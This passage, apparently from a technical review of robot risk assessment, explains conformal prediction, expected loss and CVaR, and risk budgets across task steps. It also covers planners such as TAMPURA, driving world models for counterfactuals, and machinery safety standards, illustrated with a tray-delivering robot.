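With W = 9 and W_F = 7, this is 0.88. If no process is due to take effect, the predicate still has a 1/(1 + e⁷) ≈ 0.1% chance of changing at each time step. STRIPS, by contrast, assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

The planner jumps to the next moment at which a predicate changes, rather than simulating every time step. It can also choose to wait until that moment. The robot can therefore switch on the tap, do something else and come back when the jug is full.

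The robot starts with some basic predicates, its own skills and one or two demonstrations. As in VisualPredicator, it then alternates between trying plans and learning from the recordings. If it finds no plan, it acts at random. Learning has several steps:

1. A language model proposes new predicates as short programs.
2. The software cuts the recordings wherever a predicate changes and groups the pieces in which the same predicates changed.
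3. For each group, the language model suggests possible causes, and the software picks the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity.
4. The software estimates strengths and delays. A recording shows when the jug became full but not which earlier event filled it, and there are too many possible timings to add up. The software therefore uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution over the times at which effects arrive.
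5. A search then adds predicates one at a time, as long as they improve the model.

The tests used five simulated tabletop domains: making coffee, watering plants, boiling water, toppling dominoes and blowing a ball through a maze with fans. In each domain, the robot trained on one or two tasks and faced 50 new ones with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all the coffee, domino and fan tasks and more than 80% of the others, after at most three rounds of eight practice attempts. VisualPredicator did much worse even though it received all the necessary predicates. It had to treat outside events as effects of the robot's waiting, and it couldn't learn different delays. The timing is essential, since a hand-written model that gave every process the same delay solved almost nothing.

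A learned cause can be incomplete. In the boiling tasks, the robot learned that water spills when there is no jug under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is already full. The software looks for one process per group of similar changes, which probably makes it hard to learn that an event has two separate causes.

These probabilities describe whether and when an effect follows its cause, but not whether the robot has read the predicates correctly. The grounding is again hard, because each predicate is a program that queries a VLM and returns true or false. If the VLM misses the crate in the bay, the learned model starts from the wrong state and may still give the plan a high probability of success. Perception errors could also distort the learning. If the VLM's answer about the bay flickers between images, the recordings contain changes that never happened, and the software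 may learn a false process to explain them. Developers could run the learned processes from every state in a belief set, but this would slow planning.

### Testing a placement in simulation first

In *COBRA-PPM*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2025) include perception errors in the causal model of a robot that stacks blocks. In the graph, the measured block positions depend on the true ones, and the new tower depends on the true positions, the robot's chosen placement and a random placement error. They write the model in a probabilistic programming language, in which a program can make random draws and the software calculates probabilities from many runs.

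Before placing a block, the robot considers 25 positions on top of the tower. For each one, it draws 50 samples of the measurement and placement errors and uses a physics simulator to calculate whether the tower stands. It discards positions with less than an 80% chance of success and aims for the middle of the remaining positions.

The detailed results are in an earlier version of the work, by Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*. The model correctly predicted whether a tower would stand in 88.6% of 1,000 simulated cases. For choosing positions, the comparison was a robot that always aims for the centre of the top block:

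| Test | Centre of top block | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| With placement errors, 500 trials | 74.4% | 94.2% |
| Without placement errors, 50 trials | 70% | 100% |

The advantage was at least as large without placement errors, so most of it probably comes from simulating the physics. The centre of the top block is a poor target when the blocks below are off-centre.

The do-operator itself made no difference to these results. The robot chooses a position using only measurements that the model includes, so no hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome. Conditioning on the position then gives the same probability as intervening on it. The distinction would matter if the robot learned from placements that people had chosen for reasons it couldn't see. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023) uses a causal model to remove this kind of confounding bias from a POMDP planner.

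The noise model was also inaccurate. It uses the same standard deviation in every direction, 1.57 cm for placements, but the measured standard deviations were 1.79 cm and 2.77 cm along the two horizontal axes and 0.15 cm vertically. If the 2.77 cm errors followed a bell curve, about 18% of blocks aimed at the centre of a 7.5 cm block would land with their own centres past its edge. Only 5.8% of the trials failed, so the errors probably don't follow a bell curve. Cannizzaro and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real household robot without retuning it. They leave counterfactual questions to future work.

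### Driving actions nobody took

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, from the ICML 2026 programme, uses the driving simulator MetaDrive to test manoeuvres that would be too dangerous to try in a real car. For a recorded driving state, its benchmark evaluates the waypoints and speeds that a planner could have chosen and records whether each is safe over a short horizon. The most dangerous mistake is a "false-safe" decision, which accepts an action that leads to harm.

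The paper's model, NeSyWM, starts with a neural network that predicts how an internal representation changes after an action. It adds symbolic variables for risks and an "energy" term that penalises conflicts with rules. The model also learns to rank candidate actions during training. A safety shield then uses calibrated thresholds to make decisions that a person can trace.

A model trained only on positive examples reached a very low validation loss but still made many false-safe decisions. This can happen because dangerous actions are rare, so a model that accepts every candidate action is still right most of the time. Training with the energy-based rules reduced false-safe decisions on held-out data. The abstract calls the reduction substantial but gives no rates. A larger run trained NeSyWM and a baseline, BaseWM, on the same 194,470 windows of driving data.

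*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures a similar problem in video-generating models. Ordinary driving data contain almost no collisions, because drivers usually brake in time. The paper tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 real collisions. Each model received the camera view from half a second before the collision and the path the car actually took. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the predicted car left the specified path, for example by slowing down. In effect, the models treated the path as an observation about a typical driver, who would have braked, rather than as an instruction to keep going.

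A new model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, predicted 86% of the collisions. It also falsely predicted a collision in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same source, compared with 2% for each of the older models. In a road test with a pedestrian dummy, the software had to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the software chose to brake in all 30 decisions with the new model and in 9 of 30 with Vista. The improvement did not require a causal graph. It came from examples of what follows a dangerous action and from a training objective that emphasised other road users.

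A counterfactual in the strict sense requires three steps: inferring the state of the world from the whole recording, changing the action, and predicting the outcome from that state. Predicting the result of a different action isn't enough without the first step. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red car that emerges from a side street. An investigator wants to know what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle carrying it had accelerated. The red car would still have emerged, but a driving model that receives only the earlier images and the new action has no information about it.

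Zhang and colleagues tested this on 186 simulated cases, in which they could replay the same world with a different action. Their main score is 0 if the predicted video matches a replay without the event and 1 if it matches the true replay. For cars emerging from side streets, Vista scored 0.29 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.25. The scores rose to 0.75 and 0.74 when software transferred the camera's recording into the new view and the same models filled in the rest. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test doesn't cover drivers who react. The method is useful for investigating accidents, but a robot choosing its next action has no recording of what happens afterwards.

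### Coverage for untried actions

Conformal prediction has the same problem as the table of dropped trays, because developers can calibrate only on the outcomes of actions the robot took. Suppose they calibrate a bound on how far a tray slides during fast trips, and only 20% of those trips carried heavy trays. If the robot then starts moving fast on every trip, half the trays on its fast trips will be heavy, and coverage will fall if the bound fails more often for heavy trays. Moving fast on every trip has caused a covariate shift, like the one from daylight to dusk photos.

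*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) corrects it by weighting. Operators chose fast movement for 20% of heavy trays and 80% of light ones, so each fast trip with a heavy tray gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each one with a light tray gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 100 heavy and 400 light trays that were moved fast then count equally, which matches the full records of 500 trays of each kind. The coverage guarantee holds exactly if an experiment assigned the speeds at random with known probabilities. With ordinary records, it holds only approximately, for large samples, and only if no hidden factor affects both the choice of speed and the outcome.

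*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) concludes that the assumptions needed for such records are often hard to justify. *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (2024) calls the assumption of no hidden common causes unverifiable and unrealistic in practice.

Adaptive thresholds don't remove the bias. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, prove that a method can keep its coverage for the actions taken while failing for the alternatives. In one test, in which the least likely action could have a probability as low as 0.1%, a nominal 90% set covered only about 42% of the outcomes that this action would have had. Their correction keeps a separate error rate for each action and divides each miss by the probability of choosing that action:

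new α(action) = old α(action) + γ × (α − miss/probability of choosing the action).

If the robot didn't choose the action, the miss term is zero. If it had a 5% probability of choosing the action, one miss counts as 20. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, that miss lowers the action's error rate from 0.1 to almost zero, so the next prediction set includes nearly every outcome. Rare actions therefore give unstable sets unless the robot collects a lot of data or adjusts more slowly.

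When a robot compares actions, it tends to choose the ones that errors make look best, so prediction sets with correct coverage for each action can still have too little coverage for the chosen one. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) presents a method that guarantees coverage for the action the robot selects by comparing the worst outcome in each set. Zheng and Jin tested it in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment.

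Weighting can't make up for cases missing from the data, so every action needs some chance of being chosen in every situation. At a minimum probability of 1%, 10,000 deliveries provide only about 100 examples of the rarest action. For actions such as driving towards a pedestrian, even a 1% chance is unacceptable. Developers can generate those examples in a simulator, but the coverage then applies to simulated pedestrians.

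## How do these uncertainties become an estimate of operational risk?

Whether the robot should set down the tray depends on its 5.5% chance of being outside the bay, the harm a misplaced tray would do, what else could go wrong and how often the robot makes such placements.

### Weighing a mistake by its cost

The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the possible states:

expected loss(a) = Σ P(s) × L(s, a), summed over all states s,

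where L(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in state s. Suppose a misplaced tray costs 100. Placing the tray now then costs 0.055 × 100 = 5.5 on average. Asking a person costs 5, if the answer is always right. A second look costs 2 and cuts the chance of error to 1%, so its total is 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, and the robot should look again.

If the tray holds only empty cups and misplacing the tray carries a loss of 20, the average loss is 1.1 for placing it now, 5 for asking and 2.2 for looking again. The robot should therefore place the tray at once, even though its confidence hasn't changed. At this confidence, placing now has the lowest average loss when a mistake carries a loss below about 44, looking again is best between 44 and 300, and asking is best above 300, so a fixed confidence cut-off can't suit all three cases.

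The probabilities have to be calibrated. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that treating a calibrated forecast as correct gives the best average result of any rule that uses only the forecast. If the forecast isn't calibrated, the robot can choose a worse action. For example, if the wheels slip and the real chance of being outside is 21%, placing the empty cups has an average loss of 4.2 instead of 1.1, and the second look would have been better.

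The losses also need a common unit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose money, though this still requires someone to put a price on an injury. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough to cover the costs the robot might cause, and they define the risk as the size of that deposit.

### Limiting the bad outcomes

Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing 100 like a certain loss of 1. Developers who want to limit bad outcomes directly can use a chance constraint:

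P(L > ℓ) ≤ δ.

With ℓ = 10 and δ = 5%, the constraint rules out placing now, which has a 5.5% chance of a loss above 10, and allows the other two actions. It also rules out placing the empty cups, although that has the lowest expected loss. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a chance constraint does not account for how far a loss exceeds the limit. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 both pass. They consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for losses that vary in size.

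Value at risk instead fixes a probability β and gives the smallest loss ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ β. For placing now, it is 100 at β = 5% and zero at β = 6%, so raising β slightly can hide the whole risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share β of cases. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define it as

CVaR(L) = min over z of {z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/β}.

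At β = 10%, the worst tenth of cases consists of the 5.5% in which the robot misplaces the tray and another 4.5% with no loss. The average loss in that tenth is 5.5/0.10 = 55, and the formula gives the same result with z = 0. Akella and colleagues also give a simpler description, the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, but it fails here because the value at risk is zero. Every loss is at least zero, so the average would include all cases and come to only 5.5.

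| Action | Expected loss, mistake costs 100 | CVaR at 10%, mistake costs 100 | Expected loss, mistake costs 20 | CVaR at 10%, mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place now | 5.5 | 55 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Look again | 3 | 12 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Minimising CVaR means asking when a mistake carries a loss of 100 and taking a second look when the loss is 20. Both choices are more cautious than those that minimise expected loss. At β = 1, CVaR equals the expected loss, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the worst-case loss.

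CVaR also gives some protection against overconfidence. At the 10% level, it equals the highest possible expected loss when each outcome's true probability can be up to ten times its stated probability. For placing now, the worst case under this limit is a 55% chance of losing 100.

The choice of measure also matters for fleets. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100. At β = 5%, the value at risk is zero for each robot but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. By contrast, the CVaR of a pair can never exceed the sum of the two separate CVaRs. However, CVaR takes a lot of data to estimate, because at β = 1% an estimate from 1,000 runs depends on the worst ten.

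### Why a prediction set gives no expected loss

Suppose one bay has a probability of 0.945 of containing the robot and another has 0.999. Conformal prediction returns {true} for both, even though placing the tray has an expected loss of 5.5 in the first bay and 0.1 in the second. With 95% coverage and a maximum loss of 100, missed states can add at most 5 to the average loss over all cases, but we can't tell from the set how much they add in a particular case.

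Prediction sets support worst-case decisions. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), the robot finds each action's worst loss over the states in the set and picks the action for which it is smallest. The robot's actual loss is then no greater than this worst-case loss, with a probability at least equal to the set's coverage. If the set is {true}, the robot places the tray. If it contains both true and false, the worst losses are 100 for placing, 102 for looking again and 5 for asking, so the robot asks. It never looks again, even though that has the lowest expected loss when the probability of true is 0.945.

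Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is best for limiting value at risk, provided the prediction sets are designed for the losses involved. The best sets don't always come from a single threshold on a score, so ordinary conformal sets can make a robot more cautious than necessary. Their experiments covered medical diagnosis and recommendations, not robots.

### Controlling the average loss

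Conformal risk control bounds an average loss directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it increases. For the tray, λ could be a safety margin. The robot places the tray only if its estimated distance inside the line is at least λ, and otherwise it asks. From n recorded cases, the developers calculate the average loss R(λ) for each setting and choose the smallest λ for which

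n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest acceptable average loss and B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the new case having a loss of B.

Suppose B is 100 and the developers accept an average damage of 1 per delivery. They need at least 99 recorded deliveries, and with exactly 99, the chosen margin must have prevented all damage. With 199 deliveries, the damage can total at most 100, such as one ruined tray or five spills of 20 each. With 999, it can total at most 900. The recordings must include placements that the final rule would avoid, so the developers have to make the recordings where a misplaced tray does no harm.

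The guarantee has several conditions:

- The recorded cases and the new case are exchangeable.
- A larger λ never increases the loss in any case.
- No loss exceeds B, and the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below α.
- The loss is right-continuous in λ, a technical condition on how it behaves where it jumps.

In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of missed polyp pixels and measured 9.9%. But the method controls only an average, and a mean damage of 1 could come from a slight spill on every trip or a ruined tray on one trip in a hundred.

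The second condition excludes many sensible losses. If the developers include a penalty for questions, a larger margin reduces damage but adds questions, so the total loss can rise. The original method can then fail completely, with an average loss close to B. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves weaker guarantees for such cases. With 1,000 independent examples and 101 possible settings, the general bound lets the average loss exceed its target by 7.5% of the maximum loss. For the tray, that excess would be 7.5, more than the loss of 5.5 from placing the tray with no safeguard. The bound also requires a setting that never causes any loss, which the tray example lacks because asking always adds a loss of 5. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that the excess shrinks at a similar rate, in proportion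 to √(ln m/n) for m settings and n examples.

A more promising use is to control how often the robot is wrong when it acts without help, which ordinary coverage doesn't do. Angelopoulos bounds this error rate by

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of ranks by which the confidence threshold moves when the developers leave out one example. If α = 5%, n = 999 and K averages 5, the extra term is just under one percentage point. The published proof actually bounds errors as a share of all cases, so the extra term should be divided by the share in which the robot acts. If it acts in half of them, the bound is 6.9% instead of 5.95%.

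### One bound for the whole task

A delivery can fail for reasons that no single method covers. Suppose the planner finds a plan that works from every state in its belief set and for every path in its forecast region. The set misses the true state with a probability of 5%, a person leaves the forecast region with 3%, and the arm fails to carry out the plan with 2%. The delivery can fail only if at least one of these happens, so

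P(failure) ≤ 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10.

This bound is the Bonferroni sum applied to the parts of a system, so it holds even when the errors are dependent, as when poor light causes both a wrong state and a bad forecast. If the three errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.7%, only slightly below the bound.

Leaving a term out of the sum is a bigger danger. KnowNo's kitchen robot met its target rate for correct plans but completed tasks at a lower rate, because the guarantee didn't cover its movements. The sum above has no term for a wrong task rule or for a sloping floor that no predicate represents. Each percentage must also hold for the cases in which the robot acts, not just on average over all cases. Calibrated safety probabilities like those of Mao and colleagues predict the outcome directly, without a sum, but they don't identify which part is likely to fail.

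To turn the bound into a loss, developers can weight each term by its severity. Suppose a wrong state costs up to 100, a person outside the forecast region up to 1,000 and a failed arm movement up to 20. The expected loss is then at most

0.05 × 100 + 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 20 = 35.4.

The forecast accounts for less than a third of the failure probability but 85% of the loss, so improving it should come first.

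The bound gets looser as a task gets longer. If the failure probability of each of ten steps is bounded at 10%, the bounds add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing. If each step actually failed 10% of the time, independently, the robot would fail at least once in 65% of tasks. To keep the total at 10%, developers have to divide that 10% risk budget among the steps.

Equal shares would give each step 1%, which may be impossible to achieve when placing a tray beside a busy walkway. If the other nine steps take place in a quiet corridor, the developers could allow 0.2% for each of them and keep 8.2% for the placement. Smaller shares need more data, since a conformal bound of 0.2% requires at least 499 calibration examples, compared with 99 for 1%, but corridor recordings are easy to collect.

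If a robot asks a person for help at one step, it can save the unused risk for later steps only if each step's error bound holds given everything that has happened so far. Ordinary conformal coverage doesn't guarantee this. Using a single score for the whole task, as in KnowNo, avoids dividing the allowed risk among steps.

### Planners that weigh outcomes

A planner can use the probabilities of good and bad outcomes to choose its actions, instead of adding up bounds after planning. An influential example is TAMPURA, which Curtis, Matheos and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*. Task and motion planning combines a symbolic plan with the geometry needed to carry it out, such as grasps and collision-free paths.

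TAMPURA's predicates describe the robot's belief. One is true when the robot knows an object's position to within a set distance with a probability above 1 − ε. An engineer lists the possible effects of each action without giving their probabilities. Picking up an object, for example, may result in a secure grasp or a broken object, with probabilities that depend on whether the object is glass.

The planner first searches for plans as if it could choose the outcome of every action. It then simulates the actions in those plans, counts how often each outcome occurs, and searches again with the improved estimates. The planner computes a policy from the resulting small model of relevant outcomes and their probabilities. The robot executes the first action and updates its belief. If it reaches a situation outside the model, it repeats the process. If glass breaks often enough, the policy may include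 checking an object's material before grasping it.

Curtis and colleagues compared this with two common shortcuts. One assumes that the most likely outcome always happens. The other lets the planner pick an outcome but charges more for unlikely ones. The scores reward reaching the goal, with a 2% discount per step, and average 20 trials:

| Simulated task | Most likely outcome | Chosen outcome, with a charge | TAMPURA |
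|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects with unreliable labels | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Stacking blocks with uncertain positions | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Finding a hidden object | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Hitting a puck with unknown friction | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Moving blocks with an uncertain robot position | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The shortcuts did as well as TAMPURA at stacking, where the robot can recover from most failures, but much worse where mistakes were permanent or an action had many possible results. The penalty for an outcome with probability p is −ln p, so an action that works 90% of the time gets a penalty of 0.105, whether failure means trying again or breaking a glass.

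TAMPURA optimises an average, so its "risk awareness" doesn't limit CVaR or the chance of an accident. It also estimates outcome probabilities from the few simulations it can run while planning, and an accident that happens once in 10,000 attempts will probably never appear in them.

Later planners have made different compromises. CoCo-TAMP, by Kim and colleagues, uses a search cost of 1/p, which is the average number of attempts needed if each one succeeds independently with probability p. This suits a search in which a failed attempt only wastes time, but it would be a poor choice for grasping glass, where a failed attempt could break the object.

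*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model that records its beliefs in words, such as where a mug probably is. The model proposes a plan, and a planner converts it into constraints on grasps, positions and paths. The robot moves only after software tools have confirmed every constraint on the next action. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the system succeeded in 77.2% of 180 simulated kitchen episodes. The same model succeeded in 57.2% when it wrote programs that called the tools directly, and in 61.1% when it arranged the tool calls in a graph that was checked beforehand.

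The kinds of failure matter more for operational risk than the totals. In 100 episodes with something in the robot's way, TAMPAgent dropped an object or wrecked the scene 9 times, compared with 11 for the graph method and 20 for direct programs. It timed out 16 times, compared with 33 and 30. Its advantage over the graph method came mostly from fewer timeouts, and the difference in drops and wrecked scenes could be due to chance.

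TAMPAgent also gives no numerical estimate of risk. Mishra and colleagues report that, without calibrated probabilities, it sometimes keeps searching when it could already act, and that this causes most of its timeouts. Unlike TAMPURA, it can handle a kitchen that nobody has described in advance, but TAMPURA calculates the outcome probabilities needed for an expected loss.

### What safety engineering adds

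A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which someone measured it. Safety engineers therefore define an operating domain, which for the tray robot might be level, dry, well-lit corridors and trays of up to 5 kg. If 2% of deliveries fall outside the domain and the failure rate inside it is at most 1%, the overall rate can be as high as 3%. The robot has to detect when it is leaving the domain, or someone has to keep it inside.

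The general standard for assessing such risks is ISO 12100. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, covers how to identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. It bases the estimate of risk on the severity of harm, people's exposure and the frequency of hazardous events. According to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, a newer draft was open for public comment until September 2026 and will replace the 2010 edition. The standard doesn't cover damage to property, so this assessment includes the risk of someone tripping over a ruined tray but not the loss of the tray itself.

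Exposure can change the risk even when the robot's error rate stays the same. Suppose the robot makes 50 deliveries a day and misplaces 1% of its trays. Someone walks past 20% of the misplaced trays before staff move them, and one in twenty of those people trips. The chance of a trip per delivery is

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0001,

or one trip in 10,000 deliveries, which is about one every 200 days. Beside a main entrance, where someone always walks past, there would be one every 40 days. How bad a trip is depends on who is walking there and what is on the tray.

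More specific standards apply to particular kinds of robot. ISO 13482 covers service robots, which would include one carrying trays around a public building. Its second edition, which was awaiting final approval in June 2026, includes conditions for physical contact with people and information on functional safety, according to ISO's *Robotics* page. Functional safety concerns whether protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports its first major revision since 2011. The new edition sorts robots into classes, each with its own functional-safety requirements and test methods, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*.

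Showing that a failure is as rare as one in 10,000 takes a lot of evidence. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
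| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

At 50 deliveries a day, 29,956 trials take almost 600 days. If one delivery fails, the total rises to about 47,400. The trials must also resemble later use, and a new VLM or a changed threshold can make earlier trials irrelevant. Many robot experiments have 20 to 50 real trials, so even with no failures they can't rule out a failure rate of several percent.

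Conformal prediction doesn't remove this requirement. A marginal guarantee of 99.99% coverage needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, and a calibration-conditional guarantee with 95% confidence needs 29,956, the same number as in the table.

Developers need fewer trials if they split the claim into parts, as in the calculation for trips. They can estimate a 1% misplacement rate from a few hundred placements and measure separately how often people walk past. But they must estimate each probability given the earlier events. If the robot misplaces trays mostly when the walkway is crowded, people may pass 80% of the misplaced trays instead of 20%, which would make the risk four times as high.

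Backup systems raise the same problem. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of deliveries and a separate sensor misses 1% of those mistakes, the combined rate is again one in 10,000. But if glare blinds both the camera and the sensor in one delivery in 1,000 and causes an accident each time, the accident rate is at least ten times the target. A few hundred tests of each part would probably not reveal the glare problem.
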